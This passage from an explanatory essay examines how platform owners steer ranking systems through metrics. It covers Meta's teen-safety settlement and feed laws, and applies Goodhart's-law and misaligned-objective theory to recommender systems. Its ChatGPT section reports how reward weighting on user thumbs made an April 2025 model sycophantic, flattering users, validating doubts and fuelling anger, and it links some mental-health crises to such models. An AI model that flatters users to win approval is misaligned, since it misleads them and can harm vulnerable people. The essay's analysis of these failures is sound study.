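The largest case ended in a settlement between Meta and 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which a federal judge in Oakland, California, approved on 26 August. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion, with more than $1 billion for Texas under a separate deal. Only $12 billion of the main sum is guaranteed; the rest depends on whether Meta's rivals come under similar rules (Tech Policy Press). New Mexico did not join the agreement, nor did Florida, whose attorney general considered it too lenient (Newsday).

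Meta has settled with individual plaintiffs as well. In May it settled a Kentucky school district's claim before trial, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). In October it settled with another teenager during the trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Thousands of other claims are still pending.

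The table shows how long Meta would need to earn each sum at its rate of early 2025, $90 billion in six months.

| Outcome | Amount | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, shared with Google | $6 million | 17 minutes |
| New Mexico, both stages | $942 million | Just under 2 days |
| Settlements with the other states | Up to about $18 billion | 36 days |

A single verdict gives Meta little reason to change a metric that affects all its revenue, but thousands of verdicts might give it enough reason. The states' settlement is also large enough to matter, although Meta can spread the payments over ten years.

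### A cap on time

Under the settlement, teenagers get a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. They can turn off the two-hour limit only with a parent's permission (Meta). Meta had six months from late August to make the changes, according to PPC Land (2026), so they are due by about the end of February 2027.

A limit does not tell the ranking system what to maximise, but it changes what maximising time is worth. Take three invented teenagers, and a new ranking that would lengthen each one's use by 10 per cent:

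| Teenager | No limit: before | No limit: after | Two-hour limit: before | Two-hour limit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 30 min | 33 min | 30 min | 33 min |
| Regular user | 100 min | 110 min | 100 min | 110 min |
| Heavy user | 200 min | 220 min | 120 min | 120 min |
| Total | 330 min | 363 min | 250 min | 263 min |

The limit cuts Meta's gain from 33 minutes to 13. Meta no longer gains anything from tempting the heavy user, who is probably at most risk, but it gains as much as before from the other two. Two hours is also more than twice the 46-minute milestone for the average user, so the limit may not affect most teenagers. It doesn't cap the number of sessions either, so a teenager could open the apps 60 times a day for two minutes each, although the settlement does restrict notifications during school hours.

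The agreement barely changes the ranking. In *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute pointed out that Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can switch to a chronological feed. The institute expects few to do so, because Meta's data showed that less than 2 per cent of young people used certain optional safety tools. Meta's critics had the same complaint about New Mexico's order, which left autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations unchanged (Education Week (2026)).

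### Laws that reach the ranking

Legislators have tried to reach the objective in several ways, and most of the rules stop short of it.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires | What it does to the metric |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | A public account of the ranking's main parameters | Exposes it in outline |
| Same Act, Article 38 | At least one feed not based on profiling | Lets users avoid it |
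| Same Act, duties on systemic risk | Changes to designs that harm users | Can rule out a design, but names no metric |
| New York and California feed laws | A parent's consent before a minor gets a personalised feed | Restricts the data, whatever the metric |
| Better Feeds model bill | Long-term user value by default, with public tests | Fixes the purpose and leaves the metric open |

Article 27 makes platforms state which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why, but not how much weight each one gets. A company can comply by listing watch time and likes without revealing how many likes a minute of watching is worth. A reasonable objection to requiring more disclosure is that it can help people game the ranking. Once people could read how highly X valued replies, some advised each other to write posts that provoked replies.

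Article 38 has had more effect in court. In October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to give users a "direct and simple" way to leave the profiled feed, and to stop overriding their choice. The court later gave Meta until the end of the year to comply (Reuters, 2025). But the Knight-Georgetown Institute found no measurable evidence that the chronological option had improved young Europeans' satisfaction or well-being.

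The European Commission has used the Act's duties on systemic risk against addictive design. It opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, partly over addictive effects on minors. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok denied this. The Commission can force a company to change its recommender this way, but the company still chooses what the changed version maximises.

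New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against what they call addictive feeds for minors. The laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user, rather than by what its ranking optimises. An app could therefore show every teenager the videos that hold viewers longest on average, because that ranking uses no personal data. But it would generally need a parent's consent for a feed that learned from a teenager's survey answers which videos they were glad to have watched.

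Meta (2025) sued California, arguing that the limits on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment right to free speech. The US Supreme Court supported part of this reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as expression. But the Court left open whether the same applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A company that describes its feed as a neutral prediction of what each person wants therefore weakens its claim that the feed is its own speech. Meta also relies on its users' right to find and share ideas, an argument that doesn't depend on who decides the ranking.

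### Long-term value as a legal default

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's Better Feeds model bill comes closest to prescribing an objective. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* lists the bill's main proposals. Platforms would optimise for long-term user value by default, take all reasonable steps to follow users' stated preferences, and run public holdout tests so that outsiders could judge changes to the algorithm. Minors would get a feed without profiling unless they chose otherwise.

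A ranking system needs a metric to optimise, and "long-term user value" does not specify one. Meta could argue that sessions already measure it, just as Zuckerberg called time a proxy for value. The institute rejects engagement as a suitable proxy, even over the long run, but admits that long-term value is still difficult to define and measure. This makes the holdout tests the stronger part of the proposal. If a regulator could use surveys as well as session data to compare users who had gone without a year's ranking changes with everyone else, a company could not meet its duty simply by renaming its old metric.

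Such tests can be hard to run. The institute found that most platforms keep no holdout group for longer than a quarter, and that a small platform may not have enough users to spare for one. The tests would also have to use measures that the company did not pick. The states' settlement with Meta partly provides for this by requiring an independent auditor to set or approve the metrics for judging compliance, although the public will see only summaries. The states have reason to insist on this because, according to a Meta document shown to the Oakland jury, the company sometimes complies with regulators "in the most minimal or literal way possible".

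## ChatGPT: the thumbs-up signal and the flattering model of April 2025

OpenAI steers ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in November 2022, by choosing what to reward. The owners of Instagram, X and YouTube steer their platforms in a similar way, though those platforms mostly select from what other people have made, while ChatGPT writes its own replies. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, along with other changes, and released a model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

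### Training on a weighted reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, these signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

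The reward therefore works much like a value model. OpenAI has not published its formula, but a weighted sum shows how the April update could have gone wrong. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance.

| Version of the reward | Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
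|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs added | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Main signal weakened | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but the two together put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI explains the update's sycophancy in a similar way. The update combined several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

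Training a chat model differs from ranking a feed in two ways. A feed ranked by comments can promote only provocative posts that people have already written, and authors need time to learn what spreads. A chat model writes its own responses during training and adapts to their scores, so proxy drift can be well advanced before the product reaches the public. The weights given to the training signals also leave lasting habits in the model. X can change how much a reply counts and re-rank the same posts, but OpenAI has to retrain its model or go back to an older one.

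### How the update won

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since making it ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, described how the company chose the next update. Engineers built many versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested these on some users. Users preferred the replies from the winner, known internally as HH, and four employees said that people were more likely to come back to it daily.

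This trial was a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The first two measure approval, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. The company's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

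OpenAI did have one independent check, which it calls a "vibe check", in which staff hold long conversations with each new model. Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's leaders weighed the testers' unease against favourable numbers and released the model.

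OpenAI had reasons to trust users' preferences. In December 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduced a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how GPT-4o had become popular. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users a pair of replies and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained a model to imitate those choices and then trained GPT-4o to score well with it, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

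### A weekend of flattery

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

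OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it disclosed the testers' doubts and said the decision to launch was wrong. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over such problems even when the trial with users looked good.

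The episode shows that changing the reward can quickly alter behaviour across a whole product. The change also moved the assistant away from OpenAI's written policy. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec said the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery it caused. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated blamed the excessive weight given to exchanges users had liked.

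OpenAI only partly corrected the problem. It went back to a version from late March, called GG, and told users that this version's behaviour was more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had not caused a public outcry, probably because its flattery was milder.

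### Harms that take weeks

A single absurd reply was enough to expose the flattery of HH, the April 2025 model, and anyone could post a screenshot of one. About 500 million people a week were using the chatbot with the same default personality. Faults in a feed's ranking are harder to expose, because each user sees a different selection of posts and one bad post proves little about the ranking.

In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other executives had already received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI was then searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Several families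 have sued, accusing the company of putting engagement ahead of safety. These cases do not establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and OpenAI argues that some of these people might have become ill anyway.

After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. That figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and there is no matching figure for GPT-4o, but it can help show whether a trial could detect such harm. If a new model raised the rate by a fifth, to 0.084 per cent, detecting the rise would take about 300,000 users in each group, by the formula given for Netflix. Each group would be less than 0.04 per cent of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week that autumn. OpenAI had enough users for such a test, but in April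 it lacked a measure of distress to use in one. Even with such a measure, a trial lasting days would have missed delusions that take weeks to form.

The best early evidence came from a study that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it undermines frequent use as a measure of success, because by that measure the product served these people best.

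GPT-5 flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but still unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The company took about five months after the March emails to make a safer model the default, compared with three days to address the flattery that everyone could see.

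### Time spent and coming back

On 4 August 2025, days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI set out its objective in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. It would also pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

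Rejecting time spent as a measure makes sense for a tool that people use to finish tasks. Gomes made a similar argument about counting queries at Google. But HH had also done well on daily return, which OpenAI now offered as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are good evidence of value only if people can judge what a visit will be worth to them, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes. Someone told that a poor business plan is brilliant may come back the next day but not discover for a year that the plan was poor.

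Making ChatGPT less agreeable also upset users. Platformer called the reaction to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o that August the largest user backlash in the company's history. Some people missed the old model as they would a friend, and Altman restored it for paying subscribers. When OpenAI finally retired it on 13 February 2026, 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. These users had clearly stated their preference, so asking people what they want would not have settled whether OpenAI should keep a model it considered less safe.

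In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", with a memo setting a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman went further with a "code red", asking for "better use of user signals" and a top place in rankings such as LM Arena, according to the report that Low reproduced. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. It had already adjusted its training to limit their influence, and a spokeswoman said it balanced them with expert review and extensive testing. But within eight months of withdrawing HH, OpenAI was returning to the kind of data that had helped cause the problem, because it needed to grow. It still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses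 Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Advertising and the turn to revenue

OpenAI made its pledge about time firmer when it prepared to sell advertisements. Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of its products, wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." She added that the company put users' trust and experience before revenue and that ads would not influence answers. The ads would appear below answers on the free version and the cheapest subscription, but not near topics such as health or politics.

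EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August and had reached 89 countries by October. OpenAI also began to accept certain health and finance ads in August, its fourth policy change since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). This changed which products may advertise, not which conversations may carry ads, so it does not by itself break the January promise.

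OpenAI selects ads with a system that runs separately from the one that writes replies. As at Google, though, this separation does not determine what the company rewards in training. A chatbot that ended each answer with a tempting question would create more places for ads without mentioning a product. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to do this for advertisers, but there are also no published weights or tests that could rule it out.

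A larger change came on 3 December 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that their "north star" was now "time-discounted revenue". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, he called weekly users a proxy that needs "a second step" to become revenue, and told staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years. OpenAI intends to go public in 2027, and its revenue, about $50 billion a year, was almost 20 per cent below target.

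This new topline objective need not change the reward that shapes ChatGPT's replies. It may even reduce the pressure to please everybody, because ad revenue was equal to only about 2 per cent of the company's total revenue, while sales were growing fast among businesses, which have little use for flattery when they are paying for accurate work. But the objective is hard to reconcile with January's ranking of trust above revenue, especially when a safer model would earn less.

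Much depends on the discount. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, explains time-discounted revenue as the present value of future sales. With a yearly discount rate *d*, that is:

present value = revenue / (1 + d)^years

Suppose an agreeable version of ChatGPT would earn 100 in six months, while a more candid one would earn 150 after two years, once people had learned to trust it. At an annual discount rate of 20 per cent, the candid version is worth more today, 104 against 91. At 50 per cent, the agreeable one is worth more, 82 against 67. The discount rate therefore affects how much users' trust counts in the choice, and OpenAI has not made its rate public.

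## How far can an owner steer by the metric?

OpenAI chose the reward that made ChatGPT flattering, but it did not intend the flattery. Other owners have also been surprised by what their metrics produced, and people disagree about what this implies for owners' power. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan concludes that engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their ranking systems. Critics reply that owners have plenty of power and blame complexity when they do not want to use it.

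### Limits and choices in Narayanan's argument

Narayanan starts from the complexity of platforms, where software, users and creators all react to one another. A change to a ranking formula can backfire because of these reactions, just as adding a road to a network can slow traffic. Researchers cannot yet observe the reactions fully, but this limits an owner's ability to predict the effects of a change more than the ability to correct it. The owner can still measure the effects afterwards and reverse the change, as a city can count the cars after opening a road and close it again.

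He adds that engineers have few settings to adjust. Facebook had fewer after it replaced EdgeRank's hand-set weights with learned predictions, but this was largely Facebook's choice. It could have weighted comments differently for news and for birthdays, and in 2021 it did treat civic posts separately. Learned predictions raise engagement more than engineers' guesses do, but that is a good reason to give up settings only if the owner's goal is engagement.

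Trying to stay neutral is also a choice. Facebook took dozens of measures against particular kinds of content around the 2020 US election, but Narayanan points out that demoting bad posts is different from having a view about which posts should thrive. Owners have reason to avoid such a view, since politicians on all sides accuse them of bias. But avoiding it does not make a feed neutral; on Twitter, the top 1 per cent of authors received 80 per cent of views.

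Engineers also trust the algorithm over human judgement. Narayanan imagines someone at Facebook suggesting that posts about work should rank higher during working hours. An engineer might answer that people may secretly want to goof off, and that if they do not, the algorithm will adjust. This assumes that behaviour reveals what people want, which the model by Kleinberg and colleagues gives reason to doubt. An owner can choose to check the assumption with surveys or to rely on it unchecked.

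The last step concerns harm to society. Narayanan gives four reasons why someone might quit an app:

- The recommendations are dull.
- The recommendations are engaging, but the user feels bad after a couple of hours.
- After six months, the user sees no lasting benefit.
- The user enjoys the app but reads that it is damaging democracy.

Companies can detect the first two with ordinary tests and the third, with difficulty, by running a test for months. No experiment on individuals can measure the damage behind the fourth, because it affects people in both the treatment and control groups. Owners can learn about it in other ways, though. For example, parties told Facebook's researchers that they were running more negative campaigns.

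So two of the five steps describe limits of knowledge, and the other three mostly describe choices. Narayanan largely accepts this, since he writes that engineers have "left themselves with so little control". His argument is also stronger for engineers than for owners, because an engineer has to work within a company's policy of neutrality, but the owner can change it.

### Complexity as an excuse

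Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, offer the most careful version of the critics' view. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition, and tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, and they think people can do the same with software. Their definition has five conditions:

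1. A person is morally responsible for some area.
2. They give a process or another person a causal role in it.
3. They attribute qualities such as neutrality or reliability to what that process or person does.
4. This obscures how far they caused the results themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happens.

Their clearest case is Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 ProPublica journalists used it to buy an ad aimed at people with anti-Semitic affiliations, and the system suggested further racist categories.

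The 2018 change to the News Feed fits the definition less well. Zuckerberg was responsible for the feed and let models rank it, but he announced the new goal under his own name, so he did not hide his part in choosing it. His 2020 decision fits better, because he would not accept a correction that materially reduced meaningful social interactions, and the public learned of this condition only from leaked documents.

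Rubel and colleagues hold people responsible only if they had access to the relevant facts, so ignorance can be an excuse. But the excuse has limits, which they illustrate with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. He may have had little control by the time it hit the rocks, but he chose to drink. An owner who removes most of the settings and does not measure the harm is in a similar position.

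YouTube provides evidence that some owners had more control than they used. Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer, had proposed keeping videos that came close to breaking the rules on the site but leaving them out of recommendations. The head of YouTube policy turned him down. Hmm Daily's *youtube is built to keep getting worse* (2019), a commentary on Bloomberg's report of this, concludes that YouTube's leaders "chose not to try". The refusal alone does not show indifference, since they may have doubted that anyone could draw the line fairly. But when YouTube adopted a similar rule in 2019, US viewing from such recommendations fell sharply, so the company could have reduced this viewing earlier.

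The two positions are compatible, because an owner can have little control over the results and still use that fact to avoid explaining decisions they did control. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, combined both positions in testimony to Canadian legislators published on openparliament.ca. He said that platforms have built a black box and do not know what is inside it, but must take responsibility for its recommendations.

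### Levers besides the metric

Owners can also change a platform without touching the metric.

| Lever | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion rules | YouTube's treatment of borderline videos | They miss whatever the classifier misses |
| Manual boosts | TikTok's "heating", or the reported multiplier for Musk's posts | Staff have to name the authors or posts |
| Interface design | A button for resharing posts | It spreads good and bad posts alike |
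| Withdrawing a feature | Instagram's reversal of some changes in 2022 | The company loses the feature's benefits too |

Demotion is powerful but hard to calibrate. In a simulation by Narayanan, making users 10 per cent less likely to see a post hardly changed its reach, whereas 20 per cent cut its reach tenfold. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who shares a post leads 1.2 others on average to share it. A 10 per cent reduction lowers this figure to 1.08, and the post keeps spreading. A 20 per cent reduction lowers it to 0.96, so each round of sharing is smaller than the last, and one original share leads to only about 25 in total, since 1 / (1 − 0.96) = 25. A company that does not know how close a post's figure is to 1 cannot predict what a small demotion will do.

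Interface design can matter more than any weight. In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare posts from their feeds. The reshare button let posts spread from person to person far beyond the author's followers, which no choice of weights could have achieved without it. The interface also determines what a company can measure. TikTok shows one video at a time, so every swipe is evidence about a particular video.

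The metric is therefore the owner's only general instruction to the ranking model, but the owner can also change the whole platform in other ways. Changing the metric is the easiest, because a company can adjust a weight overnight without users noticing. By contrast, when Instagram changed its app to rely more on recommendations, users protested so loudly that it withdrew some of the changes.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

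An owner who does rely on the metric needs to know how it is likely to fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. The examples and remedies below apply these categories to platforms.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores partly reflect error | Videos with the best predicted ratings get lower actual ones | Better predictions |
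| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | Ten comments suggest a conversation, ten thousand a fight | Limits on scores |
| Causal | The company raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | Keen users comment and return, but provoking other users to comment does not make them keen | Randomised tests |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the proxy | Publishers provoke readers to get comments | Changes to the metric as authors adapt |

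The simplest model of regressional failure is:

proxy = goal + random error

Choosing posts with a high proxy score also selects for large errors in that score. If predicted and actual survey answers follow a bell curve and have the typical correlation of 0.2, a video whose predicted rating is 3 standard deviations above average can be expected to have an actual rating only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. No company can avoid this problem with an imperfect measure, but it only makes the gain smaller than predicted, so choosing the video still beats choosing at random.

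Extremal failure is more dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI, says it can involve a sharp change in behaviour with little or no warning. A platform may find that posts with slightly more comments are slightly better, then rank by comments until it promotes posts unlike any it studied, for which the pattern may not hold.

Adversarial failure depends on other people responding to the metric. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer on Fox News's strategy for getting comments: "We would intentionally post content that would be divisive." Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to a story from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

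*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are partly valid for platforms. A spammer and a political party that rewrites its campaign both count as adversaries, but a company can ban only the spammer.

The size of the errors can determine whether more optimisation is useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that harm is more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible. Facebook's uncapped scores in 2019 suggest such a tail. The highest-scoring posts cannot have been millions of times more valuable than the average one, so almost all of the difference in score must have been error.

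### Rewarding only what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employer who can measure one of a worker's tasks but not another. If time spent on one task leaves less for the other, paying for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task is essential and the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed wage.

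Suppose a publisher has ten hours a week to divide between making articles accurate and making them provoke comments, and the articles' value is the hours spent on the first task multiplied by the hours spent on the second. A publisher who is indifferent between the tasks might divide the time equally, for a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If the platform then rewards comments, even slightly, this publisher moves all ten hours to provoking them, and the value falls to 0 × 10 = 0. Real publishers care about accuracy for its own sake, so they would shift less.

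This result applies better to creators and employees than to ranking software. An owner cannot weaken a ranking model's incentive by shrinking every weight by the same proportion, because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. The owner would have to reduce the score's influence, for example by reserving some places for posts chosen another way. With employees, a company can separate the tasks, as Holmström and Milgrom recommended, by giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. Google did something similar when it kept revenue targets in the ads team and out of search.

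### When an incomplete objective lowers true value

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, because neither designers nor drafters can write down everything they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens if the system pursues only what the designer wrote down.

One of their examples is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents as:

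A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The company puts only A and B in its metric because C and D are harder to measure. The table applies these formulas to an invented starting point, a chronological feed with high diversity and well-being. The assumptions are that A and B rise together, C and D fall together, and no value can go below zero.

| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Metric: A + B | True value |
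|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Very late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible metric | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The metric rises throughout. True value rises too at first, because a feed with very little revenue or good engagement gains a lot from having more. After true value peaks, each further gain in the metric takes away more value than it adds. The final 1 per cent rise in the metric lowers true value by 12 per cent.

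Here the loss stops at 14.1 because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions it has no limit, whichever incomplete set of qualities the metric contains. The conditions are roughly these:

- The designers want more of every quality, and the metric rises with each quality it includes.
- Resources are limited, so a gain in one quality eventually requires a loss in another.
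- Pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each quality adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.
- At least one omitted quality can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.
- The system keeps going until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible metric.

Real platforms meet these conditions only in part. Many can still improve one quality without lowering another. When Google engineers improved YouTube's ranking network in 2019, both engagement and survey ratings went up. Rules against illegal or abusive posts also stop some qualities the metric omits from falling very far. And if users leave when a community deteriorates, a company that optimises for retention indirectly accounts for part of well-being.

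The theorem also measures loss by what the designers want. For an owner who wanted only advertising revenue, revenue would be a complete metric. Optimising it might make the feed much worse for users, but the owner would have lost no control. Bad results for users therefore do not prove that an owner failed to steer, unless there is separate evidence of what the owner wanted.

### Why periodic correction helps, and when it fails

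Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can do better by changing the metric at regular intervals. At each review, the designer chooses the qualities with the highest "sensitivity":

sensitivity = value of a little more of a quality / resources it uses

In the example, sensitivity equals 1 divided by twice the current amount. At the start, A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and C and D only 0.07, so A + B is the right metric. By the "very late" stage the figures have reversed, so the company should optimise C + D instead. The best metric therefore measures what is currently scarce. YouTube's history fits this pattern. Optimising watch time was a good correction when the site was full of misleading thumbnails, but a few years later satisfaction had become the more pressing concern.

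The method guarantees improvement only if the reviews come often enough. Suppose the company reviews the metric after every rise of 4. It does so when the metric reaches 6 and again at 10, where all four sensitivities are equal, and stops with a true value of 20. If it waits for a rise of 12, the first review comes when the metric reaches 14, and by then true value is back to 16, where it started. Faster optimisation therefore requires more frequent reviews. Agents like YouTube's, which find improvements much faster than engineers do, leave people less time to notice when a metric has stopped working.

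Correction also fails if the system is wasteful, because the guarantee assumes that the system reduces diversity or well-being only when this helps raise the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that if the system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, a designer who wants to avoid the worst case should switch it off at once.

The designer in the model can also see all four qualities at every review, but a real owner often has no reliable measure of C or D. Narayanan's point about collective harms applies here. A company that cannot see well-being falling will keep optimising its metric past the best point.

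Even a well-informed owner has to be willing to lower the old metric. In the example, moving from the "very late" stage back to the best point raises true value by a quarter but cuts the metric from 14 to 10. Zuckerberg's condition in 2020 would have ruled out that correction.

Finally, some changes are hard to reverse. X's users kept following the political activists its ranked feed had led them to, whereas in the model, resources taken from one quality can go back to it.

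Alternatively, an owner can hold constant the qualities that the metric omits while the system raises the ones it includes. Companies try to do this by setting guardrails on other metrics. In theory, combining this approach with regular changes of metric leads to the best possible outcome, but a company can only set guardrails for qualities that it has thought of and can measure.

### Who has the power that owners lack?

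When a ranking system behaves unpredictably, its owner can lose some control over its effects without anyone or anything else gaining it. The ranking model strongly affects what people see, but it has no view about what the platform should be like. Rubel and colleagues note that we may be impressed when an autopilot steers a ship to safety, but that respect and admiration would be out of place.

Creators have power as a group but little as individuals. Publishers and parties changed what Facebook's metric achieved by adapting to its weights, but none could have done so alone. Each creator's reach depends on a system that magnifies small differences between posts. Narayanan suggests that a post which is 10 per cent more engaging than another may get a hundred times the reach. He also cites a finding that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos get 76 per cent of its views. Users can sometimes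 force a reversal, as they did at Instagram, but only when many of them notice a change and object at the same time.

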